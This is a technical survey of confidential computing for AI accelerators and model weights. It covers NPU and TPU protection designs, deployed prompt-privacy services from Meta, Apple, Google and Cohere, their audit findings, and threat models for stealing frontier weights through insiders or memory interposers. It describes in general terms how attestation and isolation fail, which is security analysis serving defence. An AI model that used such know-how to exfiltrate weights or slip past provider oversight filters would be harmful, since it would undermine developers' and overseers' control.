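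The researchers reported their 13 flaws in December 2024, and Samsung's chip division fixed them in June 2025. Jhong and colleagues don't mention any real-world attacks that used the flaws. But attackers have exploited other phone accelerators. Arm reported signs of limited, targeted attacks through a driver for its Mali GPUs in October 2023. Qualcomm reported the same for its signal-processor driver in October 2024, and for three flaws in its Adreno GPUs in June 2025.

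An attacker with root access can read any app's decrypted weights in ordinary memory, but can't read TrustZone's secure memory. Keeping the weights in secure memory while the NPU uses them would therefore protect them against a flaw like Samsung's.

### Lending the NPU to the secure world

TZ-LLM avoids moving the whole NPU driver into the secure world. Wang and colleagues estimate that the Rockchip driver and the parts of Linux it needs would add more than 60,000 lines of code to a secure operating system that has only 17,000. Switching the NPU from one full driver to another would also take 32 milliseconds each time.

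They split the driver instead. About 1,000 lines in the secure world prepare a job, start it and handle its completion. The normal-world driver keeps everything else, including power management and the queue of waiting jobs. When the secure world needs the NPU, it puts an empty placeholder in this queue. When the placeholder reaches the front, the secure driver takes over in this order:

1. It blocks the normal world from the NPU's control registers and redirects the NPU's interrupts to itself.
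2. It waits for any normal-world job to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to the secure memory that holds the model.
4. It checks that this job is the next one due, then runs it.

The order matters because a hostile operating system could otherwise start its own NPU job just before the third step and use it to copy the weights. The check in the fourth step stops the operating system from repeating or reordering jobs. The small driver runs without the secure operating system's full privileges, so a flaw in the driver wouldn't expose everything else in the secure world.

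The other difficulty is memory. A phone can't permanently set aside 8 GB for one model, but loading the model for each request can add as much as 11.6 seconds. TZ-LLM shortens the delay by loading and decrypting later layers while the NPU works on earlier ones. This works because a standard model always uses its layers in the same order.

TZ-LLM's slowdown depends on what it is compared with. Compared with an unprotected model that also loads from storage, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average across the benchmarks to produce its first token, then generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, Wang and colleagues report an overhead of up to 8.5 times before the first token, but 13% to 19% with 512-token prompts.

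TZ-LLM doesn't protect against someone who reads the phone's memory chips, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. This matters more on a phone than on a server, since the person trying to extract the model may own the phone. The operating system can also measure how much memory each part of the model takes and how long NPU jobs run, which may reveal the model's architecture.

An app developer can't add this protection alone, because it requires changes to both operating systems on the phone. The changes are small, at 112 lines in the secure system and 364 in Linux. The team also examined Qualcomm's open-source NPU driver and believes that driver could be split in the same way, but the team hasn't tested its design on a commercial phone.

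Some earlier designs avoid changing the NPU's driver by keeping only part of the model in the TEE. They disguise the remaining weights and leave them in ordinary memory for the NPU to use. Wang and colleagues cite attacks that compromise this protection by comparing the disguised weights with public models. This weakness is serious because many companies now start from a public model and adjust it.

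### Arm's newer architecture

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds realms, its equivalent of the confidential VMs in SEV-SNP and TDX. A realm can hold an ordinary operating system and a large model more easily than TrustZone can, because CCA protects individual memory pages instead of a few large blocks.

In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) built a framework for running models in realms. The hardware wasn't widely available, so they used Arm's simulation tools, and their work therefore can't show how fast a model would run on a real phone. Wang and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that mobile devices had no hardware for confidential VMs. Research has continued anyway, for example with *AgenTEE* (2026), which covers language-model agents on edge devices.

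A realm protects only the main processor's memory, so the NPU still needs a secure way to access the realm. Two research systems provide this for GPUs. ACAI gives a PCIe accelerator access to a realm and trusts the driver inside it, much as NVIDIA's protected mode trusts the driver in a confidential VM. CAGE leaves most of the driver in the normal world and uses a small monitor to check the driver's operations, which is closer to TZ-LLM. Arm has since defined Device Attach, its own version of the TDISP approach.

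### Using a network's regularity to protect memory

Replay protection requires too much tracking to be practical for a server processor's memory, but an NPU has far less to track. TNPU, a 2022 research design for NPUs that share memory with the main processor, is based on this difference.

Take the 140 GB model from the earlier examples. A processor that keeps an 8-byte version number for every 64-byte block needs

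140 GB / 64 × 8 = 17.5 GB

of version numbers, plus a tree of hashes to stop an attacker from changing them. But a model's weights don't change while it answers questions, so they can all share one number. The intermediate results do change, but the NPU writes each array as a whole, so one number per array is enough. TNPU keeps this short list in a TEE on the main processor. The software that manages the list has to be trusted, while the bulk of the data can stay in ordinary memory without a hash tree.

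*GuardNN* (2020) applies the same regularity to a separate accelerator and reports negligible overhead. It also makes the stronger argument that a host sending the wrong instructions can spoil the result but can't learn the secrets from it. A program in an ordinary TEE may output secrets unencrypted, so an attacker who alters the program can make it leak them. GuardNN's accelerator runs only a limited set of operations, and for most networks their timing and memory accesses don't depend on the data.

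This argument is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, which include many current language models. The weights that such a model reads from memory depend on the prompt, so an observer of the memory accesses might learn something about the prompt, but would not learn the weights themselves.

Later designs, including *Seculator* (2022) and *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026), cite TNPU's approach. Any of them would give an NPU a defence against interposers like DDRop, but a manufacturer would have to build new chips.

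### Shutting out the whole host

Unlike NVIDIA's protected mode, two prototypes don't depend on a confidential VM. They treat the entire host as hostile, including the driver.

Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore built confidential computing into Graphcore's IPU, an accelerator that keeps most of its working data in on-chip memory. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes the design, which adds encryption engines that keep up with the PCIe bus and a root of trust that can attest the chip's state. The model's owner compiles and encrypts the whole program in a safe place beforehand, so the host can only pass it along.

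In work published in 2023, the team put experimental support into a real chip, the GC200, and measured under 5% overhead for training on a development board. Training was up to 17 times as fast as on a processor with SEV-SNP. Dhar and colleagues criticise the design because it needs extensive hardware changes and doesn't let developers work with the chip interactively. On-chip memory is another limit. A GC200 has about 0.9 GB, so holding all 140 GB there would take at least 156 chips.

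Ascend-CC gets a similar result on an existing chip by changing only its software, mostly the firmware. The model's owner and the user each agree on a separate key with the NPU, which proves what firmware it is running. The rest goes as follows:

1. The host copies the encrypted model and prompt into the NPU's memory and asks the NPU to start.
2. The NPU removes the host's access to that memory. If this fails, it stops.
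3. The NPU checks that the operations and their order match what the owner approved, using a code that only someone with the owner's key can compute.
4. It decrypts the model and prompt, and runs the model.
5. It encrypts the answer with the user's key and gives the host access to that part of the memory only.

The firmware also blocks debugging commands. The answer is always encrypted with the user's key before it leaves, so a dishonest model owner can't retrieve prompts by hiding them in the output.

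Dhar and colleagues generally measured less than 0.1% added response time for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For a much smaller model, the overhead was 16% with 50-token prompts but under 1% with prompts of about 2,000 tokens. These overheads are low partly because the decrypted weights stay in the NPU between prompts.

The paper's loading result is harder to accept. The paper reports no measurable slowdown for the Llama models, but the chip decrypts at most 6.1 GB per second. Decrypting a model with 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each should therefore take at least 2.6 seconds, a tenth of the 26 seconds the model took to load. The tests also used only one NPU. A 70-billion-parameter model needs several, and its owner would have to protect the links between them too.

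| Design | Trusted part of the driver | Untrusted part | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | about 1,000 lines that run secure jobs | scheduling, power and everything else | 1.3–4.9% when writing |
| Graphcore IPU | none on the host | all of it | under 5% for training |
| Ascend-CC | none on the host | all of it | generally under 0.1% for Llama models |

Ascend-CC leaves the driver out of the trusted software, but customers still have to trust the manufacturer to write the NPU's firmware correctly, because the firmware takes over the driver's security decisions. A hostile host gains no new access by taking over the driver, so the kind of unchecked message that let researchers take over NVIDIA's driver wouldn't help it. The draft SL5 standard also calls for accelerators that don't rely on a trusted driver.

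### Google's TPUs

The large cloud companies publish less about protecting their own accelerators than NVIDIA does. Google's TPU is the best documented of the accelerators that customers can't inspect. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform" with properties "comparable to a typical TEE", available since the sixth generation, Trillium.

The platform has no shell access, so administrators can't log in and run their own commands. Google's Titan security chip anchors an attestation of the software, and a machine gets its credentials only after passing that attestation. Traffic between machines is encrypted.

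The paper uses "TEE" without qualification only for Google's AMD processors, and calls the TPU's protection "comparable". That protection seems to come largely from locking down the machine around the chip. The paper doesn't explain whether data is encrypted between the host processor and the TPU, or what would stop a compromised host from reading the TPU's memory. Google's own service checks the attestation, although Google plans to let outside experts inspect the evidence.

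The security firm NCC Group (2025) included the hardened platform in a 100-person-day review of the whole system. The review is better evidence than Google's description alone, but it covers one service and doesn't give other TPU customers a report they can verify.

This may change with the TPU 8tx. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes it as optimised for "secure and confidential inference". Google Cloud lists it as coming soon and doesn't say how it works.

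### AWS Trainium

AWS relies on the host's design to protect data on its accelerators. According to AWS, all its modern machines, including those with its Trainium and Inferentia accelerators, use the Nitro System. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, says that Nitro's ban on operator access applies across AI accelerators, but describes no encryption, memory isolation or attestation inside Trainium.

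AWS customers can attest the VM that controls the accelerator. DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcript of an AWS talk, says that AWS's instance attestation covers machines with GPUs and AI accelerators. The owner of the 140 GB model could therefore release the decryption key only to a VM running an approved image, but the VM would then send the weights to a chip that provides no attestation evidence of its own. This is the attached-accelerator approach, and everyone has to trust AWS's hypervisor.

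AWS has made that hypervisor more trustworthy with a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. Wilson describes 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof that one VM's data can't flow to another, which is much stronger evidence than testing. The proof doesn't help an owner who distrusts AWS or fears someone with physical access to the link between processor and accelerator.

In 2024, AWS announced that the second generation of Trainium would support an "end-to-end encrypted flow" (Rama, 2024). Wilson's overview two years later doesn't mention this feature, so it is unclear whether it exists.

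### AMD Instinct and Huawei Ascend

AMD makes both confidential processors and AI GPUs, but the two don't necessarily work together as one TEE. AMD (2026) promises "advanced security" in its new Instinct MI400 GPUs. StorageNewsletter's *AMD Launches AMD Instinct MI400 Series GPUs for Frontier AI, HPC* (2026) lists secure boot, hardware-based protection and encrypted links between GPUs.

Secure boot stops the GPU from running firmware that AMD hasn't signed, and encrypted links stop someone from tapping the data between GPUs. Neither keeps the host out of the GPU's memory, which would require isolation within the GPU itself. AMD's white paper on SEV-TIO, its method for admitting devices to a confidential VM, requires a device to isolate a guest's data from anything the host's software controls. A buyer would need to ask AMD whether the MI400 does this and can attest to it to the VM.

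Ascend-CC shows that Huawei's Ascend 910A has the parts needed for confidential computing, including a root key in the chip and a unit that can block the host's access to memory. But Ascend-CC was a research prototype with modified firmware, so a customer who rents an ordinary Ascend card can't assume that it has these protections.

| Accelerator | Encrypted transfer from the host | Isolation from the host | Attestation |
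|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU, Trillium onwards | undocumented | locked-down machine; the chip's part is undocumented | yes, checked by Google |
| AWS Trainium | announced in 2024, current state undocumented | relies on Nitro | of the VM; none documented for the chip |
| AMD Instinct MI400 | not established; links between GPUs are encrypted | not established | not established |
| Huawei Ascend 910A with Ascend-CC | yes | yes | yes, in a prototype |

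## What deployed systems protect, and from whom

Apple, Google, Meta and Cohere run AI services that use confidential computing to hide users' prompts from the company that provides the service. Other products use it to hide a model's weights, so that a developer can let customers run the model on their own servers. The same hardware can do both, but a given service may promise only one. A company that runs its own model on its own machines mostly has to reassure its users, but if it ships the model to a customer's data centre, such as a bank's, it mostly has to protect the weights from that customer.

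### Hiding prompts from the provider

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, which also stops Meta's servers from summarising them. Meta built Private Processing to offer AI features while keeping messages secret. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that nobody outside the conversation can read the messages, "not even Meta or WhatsApp". The service runs on AMD SEV-SNP machines with NVIDIA GPUs in protected mode. The user's phone checks the attestation report and encrypts its request to the confidential VM, so the keys stay inside the VM.

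heise online's *Writing Help* explains that requests also pass through a relay run by another company, using the Oblivious HTTP protocol. The relay receives the user's network address but can't read the message, which it forwards to Meta's server without the address. An attacker who breaks into one server therefore can't easily pick out a particular person's messages.

Cohere, a developer of language models for businesses, uses similar hardware for its Model Vault Encrypted service. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere, the cloud company and anyone who controls the hypervisor as parties that can't read prompts. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, customers encrypt requests with keys that the TEE generates and never shares with Cohere. Intel Trust Authority, an online service, checks the attestation, so if the server uses Intel TDX, Intel both makes the processor and confirms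 that it is genuine.

Cohere lists attacks that need "deep physical access", such as power analysis and chip probing, as a remaining risk. These examples make the risk sound more remote than it is, because an attacker can use a memory interposer without a laboratory and without opening a chip.

Google's Private AI Compute gives Google more control over the keys. According to NCC Group's review for Google, a phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software, and an internal Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts requests for a server only if that server has a token from Borg Prime, which manages the tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime checks the server's attestation before issuing the token.

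A rogue administrator shouldn't be able to get past these checks alone. But Google could have Borg Prime issue a token to a modified server that also copies prompts elsewhere. NCC Group concludes that users get strong protection from malicious insiders but not from Google "as a whole organization". It considers this gap unavoidable because Google makes the chips that process the unencrypted prompts.

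That is true of the chips but less convincing for the tokens. The servers that receive the prompts use AMD processors, so a phone could check AMD's signed report itself, as WhatsApp does, instead of relying on Google's check.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. From 2024 it ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's own data centres, so users had to trust one company for the whole system. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that the service would also use Google Cloud servers, which combine Intel TDX, NVIDIA's GPU-CC and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) identifies the GPUs as Blackwell models.

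Two of Apple's additions address the forged reports that defeat ordinary attestation. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service, so a report from an unlisted server isn't accepted. It also requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak user data, so an attacker with a stolen Intel key would still have to forge another company's evidence. An attacker who can tamper with a listed machine is harder to stop. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

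None of these four companies presents hiding the weights as the purpose of its service, though the hardware may hide them. For instance, TDX and GPU-CC would keep Google's administrators from reading Apple's models if the weights arrive encrypted and only an attested machine gets the key. Apple built those models with technology from Google's Gemini, so Google has less reason to steal them than most hosts would.

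### What the auditors found

Meta commissioned two outside reviews before launching Private Processing. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, from 12 weeks of work. NCC Group (2025) examined the message-summarising service, mainly by reading its source code, and heise online counts 21 findings in that review.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the flaws. None of them required breaking the processor's encryption:

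- **Start-up settings.** The VM loaded a configuration file after the hardware had taken its measurement. A Meta insider could have used a setting in that file to load a malicious library, which could have sent every message to another server. The attestation report would have looked normal. Meta now restricts the characters that settings can contain and rejects the dangerous ones by name.
- **Hardware tables.** The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, the weakness behind the BadAML attack. Meta wrote its own bootloader to check them.
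- **Firmware versions.** WhatsApp believed the firmware version stated in the attestation report. Compromised firmware could lie about this. The app now reads the version from AMD's signed certificate.
- **Old reports.** The report contained no fresh value from the client. An attacker who stole a VM's keys once could have reused its report indefinitely to run a fake server.

Meta fixed the last flaw by adding the client's TLS random number to the report. This stops an attacker from reusing an old report, but Sardar and colleagues have since shown that it doesn't prevent a live relay attack. Trail of Bits recommends a value derived from the whole handshake.

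Trail of Bits also reported a medium-severity problem with Oblivious HTTP. If Meta gave one user a different encryption key from everyone else, it could recognise that user's requests even though the relay hides the user's address.

Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly fixed four, and chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor. It also began restricting which processors the service trusts and publishing the identities of approved machines, as Apple does with its ledger.

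NCC Group found less serious problems in its review of Google's system. Timing differences in the relay might reveal who sent a request under certain conditions, but NCC Group judged this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users makes it difficult to match requests to senders. Other flaws could interrupt the service. The library that sets up encrypted sessions also didn't cover the full exchange of messages, which might allow attacks on the protocol.

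NCC Group gave its detailed findings to Google privately and published a summary, whereas Trail of Bits published its full report on Meta's system. The Google review also left out the AMD platform that the system depends on. So although NCC Group reported less, that doesn't mean Google's system is safer. Both reviews are good evidence of what a few specialists could find in a limited time, and NCC Group warns that no such review can be exhaustive.

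### Who can check the software

An audit covers one version of a service, so users also need a way to check what runs afterwards. Cohere comes closest to offering this. It says its container images and build process are open source and that anyone can rebuild the VM image and compare the measurements. Some firmware from the chip makers and the cloud company remains closed.

Apple says it will publish all the programs in the Google Cloud version in compiled form and give researchers access to live machines in a special research mode. Compiled programs are harder to study than source code, but an expert can still look for a hidden function in them. Apple and Google also wrote an open-source version of the host software for the service.

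Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress on reproducible builds but hasn't fully achieved them, so an outsider can't confirm that the approved image came from the code the auditors read. Google publishes only hashes of its server programs. The public list makes it harder for Google to swap in a special version for one target without leaving a record, but a hash doesn't show what a program does.

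### Hiding weights from the customer

SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, needs almost the reverse of Meta's service. Some companies won't send their data to an outside provider, so SpaceXAI wants to let them run its models in their own buildings, on Dell servers. NVIDIA announced in May 2026 that SpaceXAI would offer its latest models this way. NVIDIA also presents the two companies as users of its protected mode on Blackwell GPUs.

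In NVIDIA's reference design for such installations, the developer keeps sole control of the weights and source code, and the customer controls the inputs, outputs and logs. NVIDIA says the decryption key for the weights goes only to attested memory, so the customer's administrators can run the model but not copy it.

The prompts stay private because they never leave the customer's network. But the customer can't read the source code of the program that handles them, so the customer has to block the program's outside connections, except those it needs to renew its key, and monitor what it sends over the connections that remain.

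Confidential computing is hardest when the model runs in a building owned by the customer, who might steal the weights. Guards and cameras don't help the developer if the customer controls them. The customer could spend months on an attack, and an interposer like DDRop's is cheap. A list of approved processors doesn't help either, because the customer has physical access to the approved processor.

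The threat of a lawsuit would probably deter a well-known bank more than the hardware would. It would be less likely to deter a customer backed by a hostile government. A developer could limit the damage by offering only models that it could tolerate losing.

In October 2026 NVIDIA extended the idea to rented servers with Confidential Bare Metal, which gives a developer a whole machine instead of a virtual one and lets the developer manage the software. NVIDIA says this leaves the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to Model Vault and that Google Cloud will support it on machines with NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 system. The provider's hypervisor no longer runs on the developer's machine, but the provider still has physical access to it.

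### AWS Nitro's restricted operators

AWS protects customers mainly by limiting what its own staff can do. Operators manage a Nitro machine through a fixed set of commands, which AWS authenticates and logs. No command reads a customer's memory, and the machine has no general login for staff. When NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023, it found no gap that would undermine these claims.

The restrictions should stop a curious or bribed technician who uses the normal tools. But AWS also vouches for its own machines, so its customers, much like users of Google's service, are protected from individual employees but not from the company acting as a whole.

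| System | Are weights hidden from the host? | Are prompts hidden from the provider? | Who controls the keys? | Who can check the software? | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on Google Cloud | probably, but not a stated aim | yes | a separate confidential VM | researchers | NVIDIA GPU-CC |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google is also the host | from staff, not from Google as a whole | Google | auditors; others see hashes | hardened TPU |
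| Meta Private Processing | not a stated aim | yes | the confidential VM | auditors | NVIDIA GPU-CC |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | probably, but not a stated aim | yes | the TEE | anyone, except for some firmware | NVIDIA GPU-CC |
| SpaceXAI through Dell | yes | they stay with the customer | the developer, in NVIDIA's design | not established | NVIDIA GPU-CC |
| AWS Nitro | from staff, not from AWS as a whole | depends on the customer's software | AWS or the customer | AWS and its auditors | GPUs and AWS's own chips |

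The answers assume that the hardware works as its makers intend.

### What frontier developers say about their own weights

Anthropic has published the most detailed plan for protecting a frontier model's weights in the cloud. Its 2025 post describes research, and Anthropic says it is too soon to predict which designs or features will follow.

Anthropic proposes a small loader program in a separate virtual machine as the only part of the inference server that handles decrypted weights and prompts, so the rest of the server can stay outside the trusted area. The loader looks like an accelerator to the rest of the server. It accepts encrypted data, decrypts it, passes it to the real chip and returns encrypted results. It runs only programs signed by an internal build server, which requires several engineers to review the code. Anthropic could then change the rest of the server often without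 putting the weights at risk.

A security chip records each stage of the loader's start-up, and a key server releases the weights' key only if the record is correct. However, Anthropic wrote that encrypted memory shared between the processor and an accelerator was not yet well established. Until it was, Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. The published design therefore doesn't protect against the host.

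Anthropic also has to protect its weights on several kinds of hardware. The blogger elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the company uses AWS's chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs across three large clouds, and argues that weights are only as safe as the weakest chip or data centre that holds them. The SpaceXAI arrangement would protect only Anthropic's copies on NVIDIA hardware.

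By 2026, other developers had gone further in public. Google and SpaceXAI have both publicly linked confidential computing to models they place on other companies' machines. According to NVIDIA, Google offered Gemini 3.0 in preview on Dell servers with NVIDIA's protected mode. ServeTheHome reports that Dell also has on-premises partnerships with OpenAI, Mistral AI and others, and asks why Anthropic is absent. These partnerships don't show that the developers use confidential computing. OpenAI's best-known commitment concerns prompts. It said in 2025 that its long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages so that even OpenAI can't read them.

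These announcements cover particular products. They don't show how the same developers protect the copies of their models that serve most of their users. Those copies usually run in ordinary cloud data centres.

### Could a cloud executive steal Claude's weights?

In 2025, critics of Anthropic argued online that a senior executive at one of its cloud providers could steal Claude's weights. In their scenario, the executive goes to a server that runs Claude, or sends someone, and either makes the machine write the weights to a disk or reads them from the memory bus. The weights have to be decrypted while the model runs. The critics said that no security specialist they knew would expect a normal data centre to be secure against its own management.

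The critics also pointed out that Pattern Labs and Anthropic had themselves listed features that the cloud providers lacked and that a developer would need before it could stop trusting them. They thought that Anthropic's safety policy promised protection against such an attacker and that the company didn't have it. They were not complaining that Anthropic's security was unusually poor.

A defender replied that companies routinely rent machines from providers they can't fully exclude, and use other controls to reduce the risk. As the defender understood it, the weights ran in a locked-down environment that received keys only when needed, inside buildings designed to resist insiders. The same cloud companies host top-secret work for the US government. The defender asked the critics to name a specific kind of attack and explain why these controls wouldn't stop it. The critics answered that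 the government work runs in special facilities and that, as far as they knew, Claude runs in ordinary ones.

The critics have the better argument about the technology. Anthropic wrote in its post that it relied on its providers for physical security, and the interposer attacks show that an attacker with physical access to a machine can defeat its confidential computing protections. Limits on network traffic wouldn't help much either, because a thief at the server can carry the data out on a disk.

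It is still unclear whether the other controls would work. An executive usually can't walk into a server hall alone, and would need to find the right machine and recruit technicians who might report the theft. But an executive may be able to change the rules that would normally catch a technician. To judge this, the public would need an outside audit of the sites that run Claude, or a test in which a cooperating executive tries to get a dummy file out. A description of the hardware isn't enough. The critics' informal conversations with Anthropic employees, who made no firm claims, are weak evidence either way.

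### Risks outside the protected boundary

Hardware isolation doesn't protect data that the program inside it discloses. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of someone who runs a personal AI agent in an AWS Nitro Enclave and checks its attestation. The agent sends its prompts to Claude over the internet, so Anthropic receives them even though the enclave is working correctly.

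An attacker can also exploit a bug in any serving program, since all of them have to read requests from untrusted users. A request that takes over the program gives the attacker access to whatever it holds. Apple limits the damage by reading incoming data in a separate process, restarting the inference software often and keeping the keys in another confidential VM. Anthropic's small loader also limits the damage for weights, although the build server that signs its programs then becomes a valuable target.

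**Theft before encryption.** A thief doesn't need to attack a protected server if an unprotected copy of the model exists elsewhere. Training software regularly saves the whole model so that training can resume after a failure. If a 60-day run saves the 140 GB model every four hours, it produces 360 copies, or about 50 TB. Researchers then use some of these copies to test the model or train it further.

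Developers can also train models in protected mode, with the slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured. But researchers need to inspect and change a model in ways that a serving program never does, so allowing only approved code would hamper their work. The weights are probably easiest to steal during training, and the services compared here don't protect them then.

**Misuse by authorised users.** A customer with a valid account can ask a model for help with a cyberattack. Confidential computing protects that request like any other, and may hide the misuse from the provider. Filters inside the boundary can partly solve this. In Google's service, a separate protected server checks each answer against Google's policies before it goes back to the phone. Anthropic has suggested that its loader could run only requests signed by a safety classifier, a program that checks whether a request is dangerous.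 Gloria Z argues that attestation could prove to regulators that every request passes through such filters, without revealing users' messages to them.

Filters make mistakes, so providers usually want people to review the most serious cases. OpenAI said its planned system might send some conversations to a small team of reviewers, for example if someone's life were in danger. Those conversations would have to leave the protected area, and users would have to trust OpenAI not to send out more. When a model runs on a customer's own servers, the developer may have no way to receive conversations for review. In NVIDIA's design the customer decides what to log, so a developer could keep its weights secret and never learn what the customer uses them for.
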